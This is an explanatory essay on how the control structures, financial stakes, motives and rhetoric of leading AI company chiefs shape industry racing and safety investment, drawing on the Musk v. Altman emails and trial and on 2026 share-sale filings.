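# How the ambitions and public statements of AI company leaders affect competition and safety

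## Who leads the main AI companies, and what can they decide?

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training such a model takes computing equipment worth billions of dollars, so few companies can do it. As of December 2026, the chief executives of the best-known ones are Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Elon Musk at SpaceX (which owns xAI), and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. They decide, or at least approve, how soon new systems are released to the public and how much testing comes first.

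Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and later fell out. Musk then set up xAI as a rival. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, took over xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a type of document US companies file before selling shares to the public. Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Zuckerberg founded Facebook, which became Meta.

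### Who can remove them

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. None of the five works under exactly this arrangement.

Musk is the hardest to remove. He is SpaceX's chief executive, chairman and chief technical officer. The company's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Before its share sale in mid-2026, SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes afterwards. Tully (2026) reported in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* that only Class B holders can vote him out as chief executive, chairman or board member, and Musk controls the Class B votes. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, three officials responsible for public pension money in New York and California, objected before the sale in their *Letter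 to SpaceX*. They called him essentially "unfireable" and judged the structure more restrictive than those of Meta and Alphabet.

At Meta, Zuckerberg has a milder form of the same protection. His shares carry extra votes, which give him a majority. Meta's directors could in principle dismiss him, but he could then vote in new directors. Reuters reporters Sen, Kerber and McGee group him with Musk as a founder who controls his company. Stock exchanges call such a firm a "controlled company" and exempt it from some rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent.

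Hassabis has no such protection. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose management can replace him as it could the head of any other division. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit above that management. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian and Sonnenfeld, 2026) lists them among the business builders who have shares with extra votes. Hassabis therefore only partly controls the largest decisions about DeepMind, above all its budget.

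OpenAI's board can dismiss Altman, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the board's members. An earlier board dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within days. Under an agreement that OpenAI reached with two state attorneys general in October 2025, the foundation controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The arrangement may not last. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement because its structure made it harder to list on the stock market at a good price.

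Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It too is a public benefit corporation, and it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the company divides control between two groups, each holding a single special share:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors.
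- A company that the seven co-founders own, Amodei and his sister Daniela among them, casts 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees choose four of the seven directors, and the general vote, which the founders can win by themselves, fills the other three. The trustees had much less power under the original design, when they began with one director out of five (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

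On paper, the four directors chosen by the trustees could dismiss Amodei as chief executive against the founders' wishes. They would probably struggle to remove him from the board, since the founders could keep him there through one of their three seats. In practice, the trustees' directors have not always had a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October 2026 one of the trustees' four seats was vacant after a resignation in May. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking any tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own job. The trustees choose their own successors, but they must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair,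 according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

It is also unclear how firmly the trustees hold their power. loops found no clause in the company's charter letting other shareholders override them, and supposed that any such clause was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Three weeks later the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the new filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Unlike the trust's power, the founders' power has an expiry condition. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that their special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

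Specialists in corporate governance mostly dislike founder control. They worry that a founder can sell most of his stake, keep the votes, and then run the company with little of his own money at risk. Tian responds that a company with no dominant owner is the worse danger, because a hired manager can do as he pleases. Some evidence favors founder control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that went public with several share classes since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This evidence is of limited use for AI safety because share returns measure what shareholders got, and the harms people fear most from AI would fall largely on people who own no shares.

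### What a leader decides

Votes and board seats determine who can fire whom, but most decisions that affect safety are never put to a vote. At Anthropic, trustees and founders choose directors, directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to train, price and release Claude, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

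The most visible of these choices is when to start training a new model and when to release it. Each week of testing gives rivals another week in which to release first. Leaders do not fully control this timing. In the summer of 2026 the US government twice restricted or delayed access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounts.

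Leaders also decide how to divide computing power, since chips running safety experiments cannot train the next model or serve paying customers at the same time. They sign contracts years ahead that narrow their later choices. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The share sale brought in about $117 billion, enough for the first year. The rest of the money for these commitments has to come from lenders, further investors or customers, who pay for models that the company has released.

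Leaders also decide what to tell governments. Within about five weeks in 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. All three wanted outside testing, but they differed over who should have final authority. Amodei proposed a federal agency with the power to block a release, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews, and Altman proposed an international forum under US leadership that would certify countries and companies. Few people outside these companies know what an unreleased model can do, so officials depend heavily on what the leaders choose to tell them.

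### What makes competition a race

A race differs from ordinary competition in that being first is worth so much that each company moves faster than it otherwise would. This tends to reduce safety investment, which is the staff, computing power and testing time a company devotes to making its models less risky, and the delays it accepts to do so.

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a model, and each can either test it for two months or release it now. Customers worth 100 go to whichever company releases first, and if both release together each gets 50. An untested model may cause an accident that turns the public against the whole industry, so every untested model on the market costs each company 30 on average. (The numbers are invented.)

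| | B tests | B skips testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −30, B gets 70 |
| **A skips testing** | A gets 70, B gets −30 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

A does better by skipping the tests whatever B does. If B tests, A gets 70 by skipping and 50 by testing. If B skips, A gets −10 by skipping and −30 by testing. The same is true for B, so both skip and end up at −10, although they could have had 50 each. This is a race to the bottom, competition in which each company cuts safety work because its rivals may do so. It happens here because of the reward for releasing first. If the customers divided evenly no matter who released first, neither company would have a reason to skip. A would get 50 by testing and 20 by skipping if B tested, and 20 by testing and −10 by skipping if B skipped.

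The phrase "race to the top" refers to the claim that one company's good safety practice pushes its rivals to adopt it. For example, if company A publishes its test results and large customers then refuse to buy models without them, company B has to test its models too to sell to those customers. This works only if customers care about testing and can tell whether it is serious.

A leader's own values can change the table too. Suppose A's chief executive also cares about harm to the public and therefore counts each untested model as a loss of 60 instead of 30. If B tests, A gets 50 from testing and 40 from skipping. If B skips, A gets −60 from testing and −70 from skipping. A now tests either way. But if B's chief executive still counts 30, B releases at once and takes every customer. This leaves one untested model on the market instead of two, but A has no revenue to build its next model.

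### Do leaders steer, or does competition?

One view is that company leaders steer events, so their aims, beliefs and public statements matter a great deal. The other is that competition would force much the same choices on anyone in the job. On this view, a chief executive who refused to make those choices would lose customers, then staff and investors, and finally either the job or the company's place at the frontier.

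One episode from the first half of 2026 fits both views. Anthropic wanted to restrict the US military's use of its models, including for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had rejected. Google agreed to similar terms for its Gemini models. Anthropic acted differently from its competitors, but the Pentagon still got AI from them.

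Hassabis looks like a case for the second view. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which summarizes the journalist Kevin Roose's account, portrays him as a scientist competing hard in a race he did not want. He had imagined that scientists and world leaders would govern the laboratory that built advanced AI, and that the public would see the results only after the big problems had been solved. If this account is right, he is racing despite serious misgivings, but it is a second-hand account of one man's thinking, so it is weak evidence.

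Voting control removes the threat of dismissal by shareholders, but not the other pressures on a leader. Nobody can outvote Anthropic's founders on general shareholder matters as long as they agree among themselves. Yet on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do the work of improving AI, and it will not slow development on its own.

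Nobody can fully separate the two views, because nobody can observe what a different person would have done in the same job. The five leaders also weren't chosen at random, since someone convinced that nobody should build these systems would be unlikely to found a company to build them. If all five race, the market may leave them no choice, or only people willing to race may end up in charge. If the market forces them to race, replacing a chief executive would change little and any remedy would have to alter the terms of competition, whereas who gets the job would matter very much if the cause is selection.

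## What do these leaders want, and what do they stand to gain?

People who run AI companies often talk about their motives, usually to investors, recruits or officials from whom they want something. Their private messages to each other, written before they expected a court to read them, are better evidence. OpenAI's founders left a lot of this evidence, and Musk's 2024 lawsuit against the company made public emails, text messages and one private journal. The LessWrong user habryka gathered many of the emails in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*.

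### The email that proposed OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investment firm Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime US program that built the atomic bomb. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the staff be paid like startup employees if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

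This is the inevitability argument, the argument that powerful AI will be built anyway, so it is better that the speaker's company builds it first. Altman put it in a few lines. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over what happens next.
3. We would use that influence better than the likeliest winner would.
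4. So we should try to build it first.

Altman's conclusion also depends on a premise he left out, that joining in does not itself make things worse, for instance by bringing AI sooner or making Google hurry. He gave no reason for thinking that AI could not be stopped, and he did not say what was wrong with Google, though Musk already had concerns about the company. Musk has since told an interviewer that OpenAI exists because he thought Larry Page of Google, then a close friend, was not taking AI safety seriously enough.

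A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The new laboratory would try to build general AI before anyone else, for "individual empowerment", and would treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious what that meant, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. He also suggested delaying a letter on regulation until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

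Altman wanted to keep a dangerous technology out of the hands of one powerful company, but he proposed giving the hard decisions to five rich men, including himself. By November he had moved to a more ordinary board, and the staff would need its consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity.

Fear of one rival, DeepMind, recurs in OpenAI's early correspondence. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, the engineer who became OpenAI's president, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. According to Axios, Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in large part to get to advanced AI before Google and Hassabis.

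The founders' public idealism also had a practical use in recruiting. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, a scientist OpenAI had hired away from Google, replied that the "Open" in the name meant sharing the benefits. He wrote that OpenAI could stop sharing the science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, if only for recruitment. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

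### Who would control OpenAI

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more money. Sutskever argued in a July email that AI had always lacked fast enough computers, and that buying them would take a lot of capital. Brockman reported the same month that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. So they began to negotiate over a for-profit company, but fell out over who would be in charge.

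Musk wanted more than half the shares, according to a text message from Brockman. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. He would appoint four members of the board as it grew to sixteen, and he said a quarter was the least influence he was comfortable with. In August Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who relayed messages between the two sides, had told him that Sutskever and Brockman insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would ever have absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Musk called this "very annoying" and asked her to encourage them to go and start a company.

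On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. It is probably the most revealing document in the collection.

They wrote to Musk that he had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but that the negotiation had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him. He had told them he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying that he hated being a chief executive. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

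They had different doubts about Altman. "We don't understand your cost function," they wrote, using a machine learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimize. His reasons for wanting the chief executive title had changed over time, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Nine years later, Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court what those political goals had been. Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California, The Mendocino Voice reported.

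They also criticized themselves, admitting that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. They had not pressed the question of control because they thought their own shares were good enough.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" paying for other people's startup. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. According to Zilis's notes, Altman also said that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, had found their messages childish at times, and needed ten days away to think. Musk left the board in early 2018, and OpenAI set up its for-profit arm a year later. OpenAI maintains in *The truth Elon left out* that both sides had agreed on a for-profit structure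 in 2017 and that the talks ended because it refused to give Musk full control.

The email deserves more weight than most statements about motive because Sutskever and Brockman were writing to the two people whose goodwill they most needed, and they admitted things that reflected badly on them. Musk's reply is harder to interpret. He may have left a project he thought vital to humanity because he would not accept less control of it, or he may have refused to fund a company that others would own. The emails fit both readings, and both may be right.

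### The trial

Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business to enrich themselves. He sought up to $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk had given about $38 million, far less than the $1 billion he first promised.

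The most damaging exhibit was Brockman's journal. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017, the month of the quarrel: "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". In the same entry Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's terms, he thought, would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that they could not say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is roughly a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI's business has today.)

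In this last entry, Brockman worried that his public commitment to the nonprofit would turn out to be false if they changed course soon afterwards. The Next Web shortened the quotation and reported that he had called the commitment "a lie". The longer version still looks bad, since it suggests that he made the commitment while expecting he might break it, but it isn't a confession. OpenAI objected that Musk had picked snippets that read very differently in context.

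Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and that Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

Altman's honesty was the other main target. Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Sutskever, former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati and former OpenAI director Helen Toner, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

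Musk's case was harder to make because he was asking jurors to distrust a profit motive while running xAI, a for-profit competitor. He also acknowledged that xAI had partly used OpenAI's technology to train its models. When he spent his first two days of testimony warning that AI could kill everyone, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred the subject. She told the lawyers she suspected that a number of people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

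On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), he had known of the plans to restructure OpenAI as early as 2021, and the law gave him three years to sue. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk called the decision a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

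OpenAI defeated Musk's lawsuit because the jury found that he had filed it too late. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the jurors never reached the question of whether the co-founders had broken promises to enrich themselves. Although the trial record contains a great deal of evidence about motive, the jury made no finding about it.

### How the other companies began

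Hassabis started before the others, and by most accounts his aims were scientific. Axios describes him as more interested in curing diseases and making discoveries than in the dominance Musk feared he would seek. He sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. VandeHei, summarizing Roose, writes that the sale "suffocated" him. Hassabis hoped that scientists and world leaders would oversee the decisive laboratory. Like Altman in his 2015 plan, he thought the outcome depended on involving the right people.

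Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in January 2021. Amodei (2026) gives his own account of the reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He trained as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up medicine. By 2016 he was working on its risks and asking whether he should be in the field at all. He concluded that the danger depends on what AI developers do, so a careful company could lower the risk from its own models and from everyone else's.

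Like Altman, Amodei starts from a world in which many groups can build powerful AI. But he says Anthropic should help by setting an example, which is the "race to the top", and denies that the aim is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

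In VandeHei's less flattering summary, Amodei believes he must get there "before the reckless do". VandeHei leaves open whether the reckless are China or Altman, whom Amodei deeply distrusts.

Musk helped start OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with AI, then founded xAI in 2023 because he didn't trust OpenAI with it. Both he and Amodei distrusted the leading company and chose to compete rather than stay out.

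### Does the inevitability argument hold up?

The claim that someone would have built powerful AI eventually was reasonable in 2015. Google already owned DeepMind and had far more money and computing power than any newcomer. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever gave the reason that was missing from Altman's. He argued that neural networks were an old idea that had been right all along and had only needed better hardware, and that with enough computing power, people would find the remaining methods too. If he was right, no one person could have delayed AI for long by refusing to build it.

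Even if AI will be developed anyway, the timing is still open. Someone can be quite sure that AI is coming and still think ten more years of preparation would be worth having. Altman asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, which would be very hard, but his actual choice was between a field with one dominant laboratory and a field with two.

OpenAI's arrival probably did bring it sooner. On launch day in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had joined. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk told Brockman to go higher still, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wanted "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. A reader commenting on habryka's archive argues that the founders dramatically intensified a race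 in which DeepMind had faced no real competition.

Hassabis's view of scaling is a second reason to think that OpenAI's founding sped up AI development. VandeHei reports that he deeply doubted the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as they get more data and computing power, while Altman and Amodei built their early leads on them. Without OpenAI, DeepMind might have come to large language models years later. But Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and someone else might well have scaled it up, so nobody can say how many years sooner these models arrived because of OpenAI.

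Founders who accepted the argument have also helped to make it true. They started several of the companies that now exist, which is partly why it is much harder to believe in 2026 than it was in 2015 that one company's withdrawal would stop AI. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. In the same essay he asks governments and companies to slow the pace together, and if they can do that, then at least the timing was never inevitable.

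A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the premise that Altman left out. Suppose the leading company has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds powerful AI first, and a new, more careful company would have a 6 percent chance. The new company has a one in four chance of getting there first. Its entry therefore lowers the overall risk by one percentage point, a quarter of the four-point difference. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and that adds more than one point to the risk, the careful company's entry has made the world more dangerous.

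Amodei's race to the top would add something on the other side. If the newcomer's example also cuts the rival's risk from 10 percent to 9, that is worth another three quarters of a point, since the rival still wins three times out of four. Entry then helps as long as the hurry costs less than 1.75 points. In general, with *q* for the newcomer's chance of winning, *a* for how much safer it is than the rival, *b* for how much safer it makes the rival, and *d* for the danger added by haste, entry lowers the risk only if

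*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* > *d*.

Altman's email was about *qa*, while Amodei mainly emphasizes *b*. Amodei also grants that *d* is real. He writes that leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so people who agree about the structure of the problem can still disagree about whether to start a company.

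The remaining question, *a*, is whether the speaker's company really is safer. The speaker is usually the one who judges this, and has every reason to conclude that it is. If each founder believes that his own company is the safest, at most one of them is right, and an outsider can't tell which from the argument.

Even if leaders describe their aims truthfully, those aims may not last. Altman's 2015 plan put a foundation in charge and gave staff rewards that did not depend on what they built. Within about two years the founders were dividing up shares in a for-profit company, which seemed justified to them at the time because they needed money for computers. A founder who promises to be more careful than Google is promising on behalf of an organization that will later have investors and other people in charge. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its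 lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can check a claim like that, so it is better evidence than a statement of good intentions, although Amodei has an interest in making it.

The claim that AI was coming eventually is fairly well supported. There is much less evidence that the speaker's company is safer, and the argument gives a reason to enter the field only if the company is safer or has a good influence on its rivals.

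### Shares, pay and pledges

The leaders have very different financial interests in the companies they run. Amodei's are the easiest to quantify. According to Anthropic's filing, each of the seven founders had around 240 million shares, about 1.4 percent of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Such an even split is unusual, and the chief executive was sixth on the list.

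Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they ended their first day of trading at just over $97. At that price, the stake Amodei held before the sale was worth about $23 billion, and the seven founders' combined stake about $164 billion. Private investors had paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in the spring, so Amodei gained about $9 billion on paper in roughly half a year. The founders had registered to sell some of their shares in the offering, so they may now hold less.

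All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their personal stakes. Amodei explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay, saying he fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Sataua (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that, according to Anthropic's filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and their timing and recipients are still undecided. Amodei has already put about 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities.

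The pledge would reduce Amodei's financial interest in moving quickly without removing it. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety testing and the share price fell by a tenth, Amodei would lose $2.3 billion on paper with all his shares, or a little under $0.5 billion if he had already given 80 percent of them away. He would still be very rich in both cases, so it is hard to know whether either loss would sway him. An employee with fewer shares who wants to buy a house might feel the fall more.

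Unlike the other leaders, Altman holds no direct equity in his company. He told Vanity Fair in September 2026 that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver" of OpenAI through an old Y Combinator investment. He now regards having no direct equity as a mistake. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports his explanation that most people do not see the world as he does, so it became a "big trust-destroying thing". When people cannot see what a leader gains, they start to wonder what he wants, as Sutskever and Brockman did in 2017.

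Altman does have money at stake, though, in companies that deal with OpenAI. A document shown at the trial listed nine of them, and Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the main values at the end of 2025:

| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helion Energy | fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | payments | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | anti-aging drugs | $258 million |
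| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |

Helion, the important company here, has no revenue and has not yet built a working power plant, so its value depends on what investors expect customers to buy. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement to buy Helion's future electricity. Altman said he was recused "on both sides" and did not sign. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the two companies were discussing a larger deal.

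A recusal keeps Altman out of the vote on a contract. It doesn't change the fact that the more computing OpenAI does, the more electricity it needs, and the better Helion's prospects look. That gives him a private reason to favor growth, though probably a weak one beside his other reasons. Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, to examine OpenAI's documents before any listing, and a House committee asked Altman about conflicts of interest. (OpenAI has since put off its listing, as Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports.)

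Musk and Zuckerberg have most of their wealth in the companies they control. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, a record until Anthropic passed it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Musk also has the largest pay package. In November 2025, shareholders of his car company, Tesla, approved a stock award that could be worth about $1 trillion if Tesla meets a series of targets over ten years. Hassabis has been an employee since 2014, so he has no founder's stake whose value depends on DeepMind alone.

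### Control and reputation

Some of what these leaders gain isn't financial. Musk told his co-founders in 2017 that he disliked being a chief executive but had to be one so that people would know who was in charge. In the Vanity Fair interview, Altman said that he used to be very motivated by money but that there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". He also said that he had the most interesting and most impactful job in the world, and that he wanted to leave a mark.

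Anthropic's founders have almost completely separated their control of the company from their financial stake in it. The special share that gives them their majority carries no "economic rights", according to Anthropic's filing, so it pays them nothing. Founders keep a say in how that share is voted if they each hold at least 2 percent of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. Amodei could therefore fulfill his pledge and give away most of what remains without losing his part in the founders' majority. The founders have promised to give up most of their money, but doing so would take away very little of their power. Anthropic presents this structure as a way to protect its mission from investors, and the founders may sincerely want that.

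This matters for safety because leaders who want control or recognition have more reason to rush than those who want money. An investor can do well from the company that comes second, but someone who wants to decide how the world handles AGI, or to be remembered as the one who built it, gains much less from second place. Hassabis already has a Nobel Prize, yet VandeHei still describes him as scrambling to recapture his "glory". If control and standing drive these men, giving away shares, or never having had any, will not do much to slow them down.

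Concern for reputation can also encourage caution. A leader who doesn't want to be remembered for a catastrophe has a reason to test carefully. A purely financial investor, who can sell tomorrow, doesn't share that reason. It is stronger when the leader expects people to trace the harm back to him.

### How far private papers can be trusted

The emails are a selection, because Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits that hurt OpenAI, and OpenAI answered with publications of its own. Parts of habryka's archive are blacked out. The published versions of Sutskever's "Honest Thoughts" email also differ slightly. In the court exhibit, he writes that he and Brockman were considering a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", while OpenAI's version has "even the non-solicit agreement" in brackets, so at least one of the two texts is not exactly what he wrote.

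Private letters can also be sales pitches. In May 2015 Altman was looking for a rich backer, and he wrote to a man who feared Google that it would be good for someone other than Google to win. He may have believed it, but he might also have given a different donor a different reason. According to VandeHei, many former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things. But some of his harshest critics, including Amodei and Musk, now compete with him. Amodei's essay about his motives came out the same month his company sold its shares to the public.

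The lawsuit revealed private correspondence from the founding of OpenAI, but not from the founding of DeepMind or Anthropic. Altman, Brockman and Musk may look more ambitious and quarrelsome than their competitors partly for that reason.

The leaders may not know their own motives. Another commenter on habryka's archive doubts that there is a sharp line between sincere ethics and self-interest, because people tend to believe what suits them. On this view, Musk and Altman could both be honest in saying that they act for humanity. A third commenter suspects that if Musk hadn't quarreled with Page, he would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. If so, such people will rarely look hard at joining someone else's project to improve it. The 2015 emails fit this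 explanation, since Altman went straight from "someone other than Google" to a new organization. But it's a guess about character, and a newcomer might also have had good reason to think that he could change nothing inside Google.

The sacrifices people made when two of their aims conflicted are better evidence of what they wanted than the reasons they gave. Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017 that they would give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire if necessary to work with Musk, but would not accept a structure in which one man could end up controlling AGI alone. Six years later, Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman. Brockman resigned in protest and returned with Altman.

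## Why do they compare their work to the Manhattan Project, and what does such talk do?

The Manhattan Project was the secret US government program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It was enormous, it produced a weapon that could destroy a city, and the people who started it believed they were racing Nazi Germany. An AI company leader who mentions it may be thinking of its size, its danger or the race. The difference matters because a huge project needs money and recruits, a dangerous one needs supervision, and one with an enemy close behind needs speed.

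### Who made the comparison, and to whom

Altman compares AI work to the Manhattan Project most often. He did so in his 2015 email to Musk proposing a new AI laboratory. Andrew Marantz, who profiled Altman for the New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that analogies to the project appear throughout the early case for OpenAI.

Altman sometimes makes the comparison to convey size. In 2019 he told a New York Times reporter that the bomb program had been a "project on the scale of OpenAI" and "the level of ambition we aspire to", remarks the newspaper published in 2023. Fox Business' *Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (2023) reports that he also said in that conversation, "Technology happens because it is possible". He was paraphrasing J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the laboratory that designed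 the bomb, and the line is roughly the first step of the inevitability argument.

At other times Altman uses the comparison to convey danger. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, he said that he had felt "very nervous" in some sessions testing GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release, and that it "sort of felt like it was the Manhattan project". The American Bazaar (2025) reports that he also complained there were "no adults in the room", apparently meaning regulators. He gave no technical details, so it is hard to tell what had unsettled him. A remark like this also advertises the product, because it implies that the model is very powerful.

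Altman has also compared a rival's work to the Manhattan Project. In 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. The New Yorker, Transformer's source for this, reported that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Marantz says Altman puts China in the role of the Nazis when he talks about national security, and Google in that role when he talks about business. The founders' emails fit this, since the rival they worried about among themselves in those years was Google's DeepMind. Altman may well have feared both, but he seems to have chosen which one to mention based on what his listener already feared.

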